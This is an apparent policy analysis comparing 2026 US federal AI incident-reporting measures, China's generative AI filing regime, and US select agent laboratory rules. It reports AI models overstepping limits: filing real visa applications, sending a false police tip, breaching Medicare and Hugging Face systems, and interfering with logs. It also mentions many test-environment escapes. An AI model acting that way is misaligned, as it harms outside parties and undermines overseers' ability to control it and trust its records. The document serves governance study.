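On 2 June, Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The agencies devise classified tests of a model's hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", who often test a model shortly before its public launch.

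The order classifies models by what they can do rather than by training compute. This should catch an efficiently trained model that a compute threshold would miss, but officials need a working model to test. A developer may ask for a decision on a model still under development, so the government could learn about the model before training ends. But asking is voluntary, so a developer that wanted to keep a run secret could choose not to ask.

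The 30 days limit the government's access and do not impose a waiting period, so a developer can release its model before the evaluators finish. Tech Times suggests that companies may take part anyway, because federal testing could reassure customers such as banks, hospitals and defence contractors. That incentive is much weaker for a model that only a company's own staff use. Companies may also want to stay on good terms with an administration that forced Anthropic to disable a new model over security concerns, according to Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

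### The September Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The administration prefers the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence in general, so the Accord is not limited to machines smarter than people. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, which had signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign the Accord.

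Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. These promises are voluntary, and companies can break them without breaking the law. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding".

The Accord's audits are therefore easier to abandon than those in Illinois, where state law will require large developers to undergo audits starting in 2028.

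### The visa applications and the October demand

The White House launched its Super Intelligence Force on the first weekend of October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, which had its first case within a week of the launch.

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications during testing. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of a government form to fill in, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The applications were incomplete, and the department said nobody had compromised its systems.

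Anthropic published a report the next day confirming several incidents without naming the affected systems, and told the Force that the activity had stopped. According to Aydogan, the Force then told Axios that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The demand applied to all AI companies, including those that had not signed the Accord. Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) that the visa incident had prompted this first "action" by the Force.

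Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's leaders also warned companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The visa case is a weak basis for that warning, since Anthropic came forward without a federal order. It is better evidence that developers do not always notice what their models are doing.

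### Three dates for one incident

Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows why "delayed notification" can mean several things. One of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer gives the dates:

- **Occurrence:** the model submitted the tip in July.
- **Detection:** Anthropic discovered it in late September.
- **Notice:** Anthropic told the police in early October.

The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew there was something to report, so even a deadline of one hour from discovery would have made the report only a week or two earlier. To speed up discovery, a government would have to require developers to monitor their models or search their test logs.

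Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered it had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A short reporting deadline and a designated contact would have helped a great deal.

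The Force told companies to disclose incidents "immediately", in Hoefer's paraphrase, which leaves unclear whether the time runs from when an incident occurs or when the company detects it. Counting from occurrence could make a company late before it knows about the incident, while counting from detection gives companies that monitor their models carelessly more time than those that monitor them well. A workable rule would probably need a deadline for notice after detection and a separate duty to look for incidents.

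It would also have to specify who should receive the notice. The police needed to know that the tip was false, and they would have learned this from a report to the federal government only if an official had passed it on.

### The guidance on training and evaluation

On 16 October 2026, a week after the Force's statement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on handling such events, titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

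The document defines an **SI control incident** as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Those limits, explicit or implicit, may define the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The event can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

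This is much broader than the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. The visa applications appear to qualify, because the model left its practice environment and used a real government service. The Hugging Face breach also appears to qualify, although California officials placed it below their reporting threshold. A model that disabled its developer's monitoring software could also qualify, even if no outsider noticed.

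The definition leaves out some events that would worry a government. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent follows them, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so the attack is not the primary kind of event it is meant for. If a spy steals a model's parameters, the theft is a cybersecurity incident. The agencies base the distinction on whether the AI system is the source of the problem or its target, though it can be both in a single event.

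An **SI control near-miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, engineers might discover that a test environment had an open internet connection that the agents inside did not use. Near misses matter because serious incidents are rare, and near misses can reveal the same weaknesses sooner. GovAI had asked for laws that cover them. The federal guidance now provides channels for sharing them with the three agencies, but doing so is voluntary.

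The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents slightly differently from the full document, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that reads only the release might not report an incident it contained within its own systems. The full document is clearer and should be the better guide.

#### Evidence

According to Hoefer, the guidance asks companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, and keep logs that are hard to tamper with. Companies should then find the incident's root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume.

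Protecting logs is especially important when agents may interfere with them, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face breach. An honest report based on a log that an agent can edit might therefore be wrong.

The agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to watch a model under test. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). They do so because tests produce more data than people can read. Johnson adds that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. If that estimate is roughly right, the public knows about only a small fraction of them.

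Under other recommendations, companies would set a clearer chain of command, decide in advance when to shut down a model or test, bring in independent auditors, and involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. They would also give outsiders a way to report incidents, so that a police department with a suspicious tip, for example, would know whom to call.

The NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt the ten practices, but none is binding. The ninth is notifying the government, so three federal agencies published a document that treated disclosure as voluntary a week after the Force had called it mandatory.

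### What "mandatory" means without a statute

The White House can ask companies for reports, but it normally needs authority from Congress to compel them. The Force's statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, and press accounts of it mention no statute. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a model's escape. The demand is therefore probably not legally binding on its own.

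Prosecutors would also struggle to use existing law against a company whose model broke into someone else's computers. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intentional access without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, it is unclear who is responsible.

The administration could make the demand legally binding through the Defense Production Act, the basis of the January 2024 survey. Reports of agents breaking into outside systems would be fairly similar to the security vulnerability disclosures that even Mehra expected courts to accept. A demand that covered every false tip or mistaken web form would be harder to justify.

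Companies may well comply even though the demand states no penalty. The largest developers have just signed an accord with the president, and few would want a public dispute with the officials who run the intelligence agencies. But these pressures are weaker on a company that believes nobody will find out about its incident.

*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memorandum of 3 December in which Attorney General Todd Blanche tells federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its AI system did and what people instructed, decided and warned about. The memorandum creates no new legal obligation and prescribes no method of record-keeping, but companies that expect prosecutors to ask about this have another good reason to follow the October guidance on evidence.

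### The reporting protocol and liability relief

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first formal meeting. This began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, took on building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, so the system would cover attacks by people that the guidance largely leaves out. According to Stan, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

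The protocol could still answer practical questions such as which incidents count and who must report when several organisations are involved. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and either Google or the laboratory could have reported the incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the subjects that need more work.

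In November the Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The proposal addresses a problem that Hoefer had raised earlier that month. A candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. That information helps prevent the next incident, but it is equally useful to a regulator or plaintiff. Without some protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible.

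Federal agencies can offer this relief from their own enforcement actions, but they cannot by themselves cancel an injured person's lawsuit or a state attorney general's investigation. The Force only urged the agencies to offer relief, so a company would want to see a written policy before relying on it. Overly generous protection could also excuse the carelessness that caused an incident. The sensible compromise is to reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and completely, while keeping them responsible for the harm.

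### What developers need not say about a planned run

None of these measures requires a developer to tell the federal government that it plans to train a model, however large. The June order lets developers volunteer a model for testing, and the Accord concerns their internal controls. The October demand and guidance apply to incidents and near misses. No compute threshold triggers any of these measures, and the US has no federal counterpart to the EU's two-week notice.

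Incident reports are also unlikely to reveal a run in its early stages. During pre-training, a model mostly predicts text and has no tools to act with. Control incidents become possible later, when developers train or test it as an agent. By then the developer has used much of the compute that an advance notice would have described.

Members of Congress can still learn about planned runs by asking developers. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, notes that OpenAI had held back its largest planned frontier training run while it checked its safeguards. The office asks whether Anthropic will hold comparable runs until METR finishes reviewing Anthropic's incidents. A notification duty would routinely provide this kind of information, but Anthropic does not have to answer a congressman's letter. In the same letter, the office repeats a question from 10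 August that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed.

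## China's algorithm and generative AI filings

Chinese officials receive documents on a model's training data and test the model themselves, which none of the American state laws provides for. But they do this when a company wants to offer a service to the public, regardless of the size of the training run behind it. Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and its provincial and local offices. They make one filing for algorithms and a much more demanding one for generative AI.

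### The algorithm filing

The algorithm filing began with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. These algorithms mostly choose which videos, news or products to show a user, though the rules also cover algorithms that generate content. Article 24 applies to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Roughly, these are services that could influence what many people think or get them to act together.

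The provider must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to make public. The public text explains the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, and where and for what purpose the company uses it, according to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

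The regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. On paper, this is a registration rather than a licence, because people can use the service before it has a number and Article 25 gives incomplete documents as the only reason for refusing one. For example, a service that opened on 2 March 2026 could file as late as 16 March and might not receive its number until late April.

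In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, sound and images, extended the filing duty to companies that supply the underlying technology (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The search company Baidu therefore filed its Ernie model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer, gives this example in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024.

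### The generative AI filing, step by step

Seven government departments issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's English text, requires providers of services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing under the 2022 rules. It appears to add little to existing requirements.

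In practice, the CAC built a separate filing procedure for generative AI alongside the existing algorithm filing. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the algorithm filing is largely a formality, while the generative AI filing involves repeated rounds of testing. One said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

The Guangzhou municipal government sets out the procedure:

1. The company contacts the provincial internet office and obtains the filing form.
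2. It assesses its own model, writes the documents and sets up test accounts for officials.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it or corrects the documents, then submits again.
4. The provincial office forwards the case to the national regulator, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment.
5. If the model passes, the national regulator issues a filing number and publishes the result. If it fails, the company has to start the filing again.

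The company describes its training data and how the algorithm works. It also submits a security assessment report, its user agreement and privacy policy, its rules for data labellers, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. The guide's list does not include training compute.

Officials get test accounts with and without the company's extra content filters, so they can tell whether the model itself avoids forbidden content or a filter catches it afterwards.

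Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model can register the app with a local office without submitting a security assessment report.

### The pass marks

The current national standard for these services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. The standard lists 31 risks and sets numerical marks for the assessment:

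| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
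| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, but no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects, so a general-purpose chatbot cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.

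The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 questions for testing the model's answers, updated monthly.

Some of the requirements apply long before the filing. A company must sample each source of data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must then filter all its data before training. A developer that started preparing its filing only after the training run would lack the records to show it had taken these steps. The standard therefore affects how companies train models, even though officials see the evidence only later.

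CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly. Companies including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud also helped to write the standard, along with universities and state bodies.

### Training runs that stay outside the system

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese developer carried out the hypothetical run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations described earlier and gave the model only to its own engineers, it would not have to make the generative AI filing during the run or afterwards. A start-up that trained its own chatbot with a thousandth of the compute would have to file before offering it to the public.

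Many models probably fall outside the system for this reason. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the Chinese technology site 36Kr that China had 305 models in May 2024 and that about 45% of them had completed the filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and some of these institutions may never have intended to offer a public service.

It is not entirely clear which services count as "public". People in the industry say officials interpret the word fairly broadly and sometimes include products meant for businesses. That reading would cover more commercial models, but not a model used only inside the company that trained it. A developer could also launch abroad first while waiting for its Chinese filing.

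Article 19 also requires a provider to explain, during an inspection, where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. But this duty, too, applies only to providers of services to the public, so officials could not use it to question a laboratory about a model it had never offered to anyone.

### Evidence that filing works as approval

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy, both quoted by Bit Wise, reached opposite conclusions about whether the generative AI filing works like a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms did not need a licence and only had to register their security assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan found that regulators were withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety, which made the process more like licensing.

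The wording of the interim measures favours Zhang's view that the filing is not a permit. Article 17 requires a filing, while Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain an administrative permit where another law demands one. If the drafters had thought of the filing as a permit, they would probably have called it one.

The way the process works in practice supports Sheehan's view. The Guangzhou municipal government describes tests that a company can fail at either level, and it calls the provincial stage *shenpi* (审批), the ordinary Chinese term for official examination and approval. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. But some companies may have to keep trying for a long time, and until they pass, they are in the same position as a company that has been refused a licence.

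Apple's experience is the best-documented example. In 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would find a "simple and straightforward approval process" if they used already approved Chinese models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Device makers that didn't use such models faced a long and difficult process. Apple worked with Alibaba on a China version of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. In March 2026 the features accidentally went live there and soon disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live In China Without Regulatory Approval*.

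The CAC finally listed Apple Intelligence on 15 July 2026, along with six other AI services for phones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) called this "regulatory approval", and the state-run China Daily used similar language in an October headline, *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). The July filing covered only iPhones. Apple completed another for tablets and laptops in November and planned its first release, on iPhones, for December, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026).

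The official's remarks and the July listing are about 20 months apart. The safety tests may account for little of the delay, because Apple is a foreign company in a politically sensitive market. Even so, Apple, one of the world's richest companies, evidently did not think it could launch first and complete the paperwork later, although the ten-day rule in the 2022 provisions suggests that it could.

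Private companies can help to enforce such rules. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, telling developers that the apps lacked the necessary permits. This is weaker evidence about the generative AI filing, because the store cited the deep synthesis rules and the interim measures had not yet taken effect. But a store can check for a filing number just as easily, because apps must now show the name and number of the filed or registered model they use.

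Beijing city officials said in February 2026 that individual guidance for companies had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). A company with a finished model must still wait for an answer, so the generative AI filing is in effect a licence to offer a model to the public, although a company needs no such permission to train one.

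### How many services have filed

In China, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 apps or functions built on filed models. These figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. September and October accounted for 133 of the filings and 224 of the registrations.

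The number of filed services more than doubled in 2025, from 302 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, 2024) to 748 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The list includes leading developers' services, such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025).

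The CAC counts services, so its figures cannot show how many large training runs have taken place in China. One developer may file several services, and most of the filed models are probably far below the frontier. The CAC also publishes only successful filings, so readers cannot calculate a pass rate.

Many AI products evidently reach users without following the rules. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, officials dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the official lists. Some of these products presumably broke content rules rather than filing rules, but the figure suggests that the regulator still has a lot of work to do after products launch, even though it requires approval beforehand.

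### The officials' reasons and the criticisms

Article 3 of the interim measures commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and to "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service. The national standard's drafters argued that the spread of generative AI had created many new risks and made a safety baseline urgent. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce companies' compliance costs.

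In 2024, the lawyers complained mainly that the procedure was informal and kept changing. They disagreed about whether the company or the regulator starts it, and whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward documents. The CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering whether to reserve the full process for riskier models. Guangzhou's guide answers some of these questions, at least for companies there.

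A more serious problem is that the tests focus on the content a model produces. The insiders who spoke to Bit Wise all agreed that officials would concentrate on this, and the national standard has the same emphasis. Its list of risks begins with content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state and harm to the national image. The other categories are discrimination, commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Foreign regulators would recognise several of these concerns, particularly discrimination and the misuse of personal information.

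None of the 31 risks refers specifically to help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that evades its developer's control. An assessor might count instructions for a weapon as promoting terrorism or as "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard does not require any test of whether a model could give them. The numerical tests for models score answers to questions rather than actions. A model capable of the series of actions OpenAI's models used to break into Hugging Face could still answer 90% of a thousand questions acceptably.

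China's measures on services that imitate human interaction came into force by July 2026, and the first such service completed its filing in September or October. In April 2026 the industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures on ethics reviews of AI, which *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces in machine translation. These measures cover AI "technology activities" in general, so reviews could happen before a project becomes a public service. However, the CAC's November notice still bases the filing requirement on influence over public opinion and does not mention training compute or frontier risks. China's economic planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, which could eventually cover both.

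## Select agent registration and release reporting in US laboratories

A Chinese developer can train an AI model freely and needs official acceptance only to offer it to the public, but an American laboratory needs federal approval even to possess certain pathogens and poisons, legally termed "select agents and toxins". They include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, as well as the toxin ricin. Two agencies jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the animal and plant health service of the Department of Agriculture (USDA).

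The programme is a useful comparison for AI because it has combined notices, registration and prior approval for more than twenty years, long enough to show where each fails.

### From transfers to possession

The first federal rules covered only shipments. A 1996 anti-terrorism law required HHS to regulate transfers of listed agents, so a laboratory that sent or received one had to register with the CDC and document the shipment. A laboratory that already had anthrax and did not transfer it did not have to tell anyone.

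In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that also covered possession and use, so within six years the system had grown from recording transfers to requiring government approval. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) set out the details that December, including background checks, security plans, inspections and notifications. Laboratories had to be fully registered by 12 November 2003, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Attorney General had not finished all the background checks by then, so the agencies allowed provisional certificates.

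### What a laboratory files

To apply for registration, a laboratory submits a form listing its site, the agents it wants to hold, everyone who will have access to them, the planned work and the rooms it will use. It also submits security, biosafety and incident response plans. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*, the registration certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years.

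The laboratory must apply again and wait for approval before it changes any of these. In 2024 the programme approved 960 such amendments, 551 of which changed the description of existing work. Officials therefore hear about new research before it starts, as the US Commerce Department wanted to with training runs, but a laboratory also cannot proceed until they agree.

Transfers also need approval, and the recipient must be registered for the agent being transferred. Once a package arrives, the recipient has two business days to confirm receipt. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must tell the government immediately.

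A laboratory must also report any theft, loss or release. A release is an event that exposes a worker to an agent or lets the agent past the primary containment barriers, such as a sealed safety cabinet. The laboratory reports in two stages:

1. **Immediate notice.** On discovering a release, it phones or emails the agencies with the name and estimated quantity of the agent, the time and place, the number of people who may have been exposed, the hazards, and what it has done so far.
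2. **Full report.** It submits a completed form within seven calendar days. In the meantime it can update the first notice as it learns more, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains.

A laboratory that discovers a select agent spill must notify the government the same day and submit a full report within seven days. An AI developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to California, and its report can contain less information than the laboratory's initial notification.

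Hospital and other diagnostic laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample must report it and, in most cases, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory within seven days.

| Filing | When it is due | Must the laboratory wait for approval? | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration or amendment | Before possession or any change | Yes | 7 new registrations and 960 amendments approved |
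| Transfer request | Before shipment | Yes | 231 approved |
| Theft, loss or release | Immediately, with a full form within 7 days | No | 282 received |
| Agent found in a diagnostic sample | Usually within 7 days, but immediately for the most dangerous agents | No | 1,484 received |

### Checks on people, sites and experiments

Everyone must pass an FBI check of official records before getting access to a select agent. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the paperwork, which includes an application form and two fingerprint cards. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year, the FBI identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, mostly because of their immigration status or a criminal conviction. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

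Because a records check cannot show what someone intends to do, laboratories that hold "Tier 1" agents must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. Tier 1 agents are those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, such as the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus.

Each laboratory must also appoint a Responsible Official, who needs the same government approval. The official must have the authority to act for the institution, be physically present at the site, and ensure that someone inspects every registered space at least once a year. If the official leaves, the laboratory must notify the government immediately and can keep its agents only if it appoints an approved replacement.

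Federal inspectors visit a laboratory before it receives its first certificate and typically again when it renews. They can also arrive unannounced and copy records. In 2024, they carried out 196 inspections, and 230 institutions were registered.

Registered laboratories need separate approval for three kinds of experiment. The first is deliberately giving an agent resistance to a drug that doctors or vets might need to control the disease, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. The second is making DNA that codes for the most lethal toxins, and the third is combining the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 in certain ways. The programme received two requests in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them.

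Approval to open a new laboratory can take years. Two of the 15 new applications that the programme considered in 2024 dated from 2019. The laboratories may have caused some of the delay, since the government issues a certificate only after they meet every requirement.

Officials can suspend all or part of a registration if a breach of the rules endangers health or safety. The laboratory must then stop using the affected agents immediately. Officials can also revoke the registration, and the revocation stays in effect while the laboratory appeals. Officials did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024.

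### What the release reports show

Most releases are small accidents. The Federal Select Agent Program lists typical causes such as needlesticks, bites from infected animals, spills outside a safety cabinet, and faulty equipment or protective clothing. Of the 273 releases that laboratories reported in 2024, 231 exposed someone at work. Laboratories gave 945 people medical monitoring or treatment, and nobody fell ill. Laboratories also reported nine losses and no thefts. Eight of the losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the other case.

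Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 reports, and these accounted for 876 of the 945 people. Much of this is probably because staff handle a diagnostic sample on an open bench and learn only later that it contained a select agent, which is one of the listed causes. The government hears about these accidents because anyone who has an agent must report them, registered or not. By contrast, the state AI laws require incident reports only from developers above the compute threshold. If a smaller company's model broke into another firm's computers, none of the three states would receive a report under these laws.

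Older figures suggest that laboratories once reported very little. HHS and USDA told Congress that they received 83 reports of theft, loss or release between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. *Pathogen Security*, an article on the effects of the rules, gives a total of 727 for 2004 to 2010. Even if all 83 early reports fell within that period, the agencies received at least 644 from 2007 to 2010, or about 161 a year.

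If the two counts used similar definitions, the annual rate of reported accidents rose more than sevenfold. The number of high-containment laboratories registered with the CDC grew by only about a quarter between 2006 and 2008, which cannot explain most of the increase. A better explanation is that laboratories began reporting accidents they would previously have left unreported. The change coincided with a 2007 scandal at Texas A&M University.

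Few of the 727 reports involved serious harm. The only confirmed loss was a fungus sample that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping company's facility. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* records 11 infections, six of them brucellosis, and no deaths from the same American reports.

### The infections at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M helped with an experiment on *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis, a livestock disease that gives people a prolonged fever. According to GAO, she had extensive experience with tuberculosis but no specific training in *Brucella* and no authorisation to work with it. Her safety glasses were adequate for tuberculosis but did not fit tightly, and the bacteria entered through her eyes.

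CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and had no way of knowing about the accident. The researcher had no way of knowing either, and she fell ill more than six weeks after the exposure. Her doctor first thought she had flu, but a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April, after she remembered the experiment.

The university should have told the CDC immediately, but did not do so for a year. It also failed to report that three other workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever. When GAO investigators visited in November 2006, they asked directly whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the incidents were at the meeting, and none disclosed them.

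The Sunshine Project, a Texas nonprofit that monitored the safety of biodefence research, exposed the case after obtaining the university's records under the state's freedom-of-information law, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). The group publicised the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, the same month the university notified the CDC, and the Q fever exposures in June. On 30 June the CDC ordered the university to stop all work with select agents. A spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension.

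The university conceded that it should have reported the *Brucella* case sooner, but said it had believed that only a confirmed illness required a report. That does not explain the delay, because a state laboratory had confirmed the researcher's illness. It is a better defence for the Q fever cases, where blood tests showed raised antibody levels but nobody was sick. University officials also doubted that all the exposures had happened on campus, because one worker had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present. California's AI law gives developers similar room to interpret whether an incident "demonstrates" increased risk.

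In July the CDC sent 18 investigators, who found far more than the routine inspection had. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists unapproved experiments, three missing vials and at least seven cases of unapproved people having access to select agents. Richard Besser, a senior CDC official, later acknowledged that inspectors needed to interview more people and review more kinds of documents, according to CIDRAP News' *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*.

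The university agreed in February 2008 to pay $1 million, then the largest fine for select agent violations. The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that most earlier fines were between $12,000 and $50,000, and that the university had itself proposed $10,000 the previous September. The settlement was still lenient, since the rules allowed $500,000 per violation and officials counted more than a dozen. The HHS inspector general's record of penalties, *Select Agents and Toxins*, notes that institutions that settle such cases deny liability.

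The suspension seems to have mattered more than the fine. *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (CIDRAP News, 2008) reported that the university's new president, Elsa Murano, said she had offered the large sum so that research could resume sooner, after a stoppage of nearly eight months. Edward Hammond, who had directed the Sunshine Project, thought bad publicity was a stronger deterrent than the fine or the suspension. No American AI law lets a state halt training because the developer hid an incident.

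Outsiders would also find it harder to expose an AI company in this way. Texas A&M is a public university, so it had to answer requests for its records, whereas the leading AI developers are private companies. California also exempts AI companies' incident reports from its public records law.

GAO found that laboratories often don't report accidents because they fear bad publicity and closer scrutiny from funders, and because colleagues tend to blame an infected worker for the accident. GAO pointed to the reporting system for aviation incidents, which analyses mistakes without attributing them to an individual. AI developers have similar reasons not to report, so the White House's AI task force has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that do.

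### Gaps in the list and the burden on research

A list of named agents is clear but can be slow to include new ones. The virus that causes SARS spread internationally in 2003, yet laboratories that held it did not have to notify the CDC until December 2012. Laboratories not already registered had until April 2013 to meet the full rules. The current list covers certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses but not the COVID-19 virus itself.

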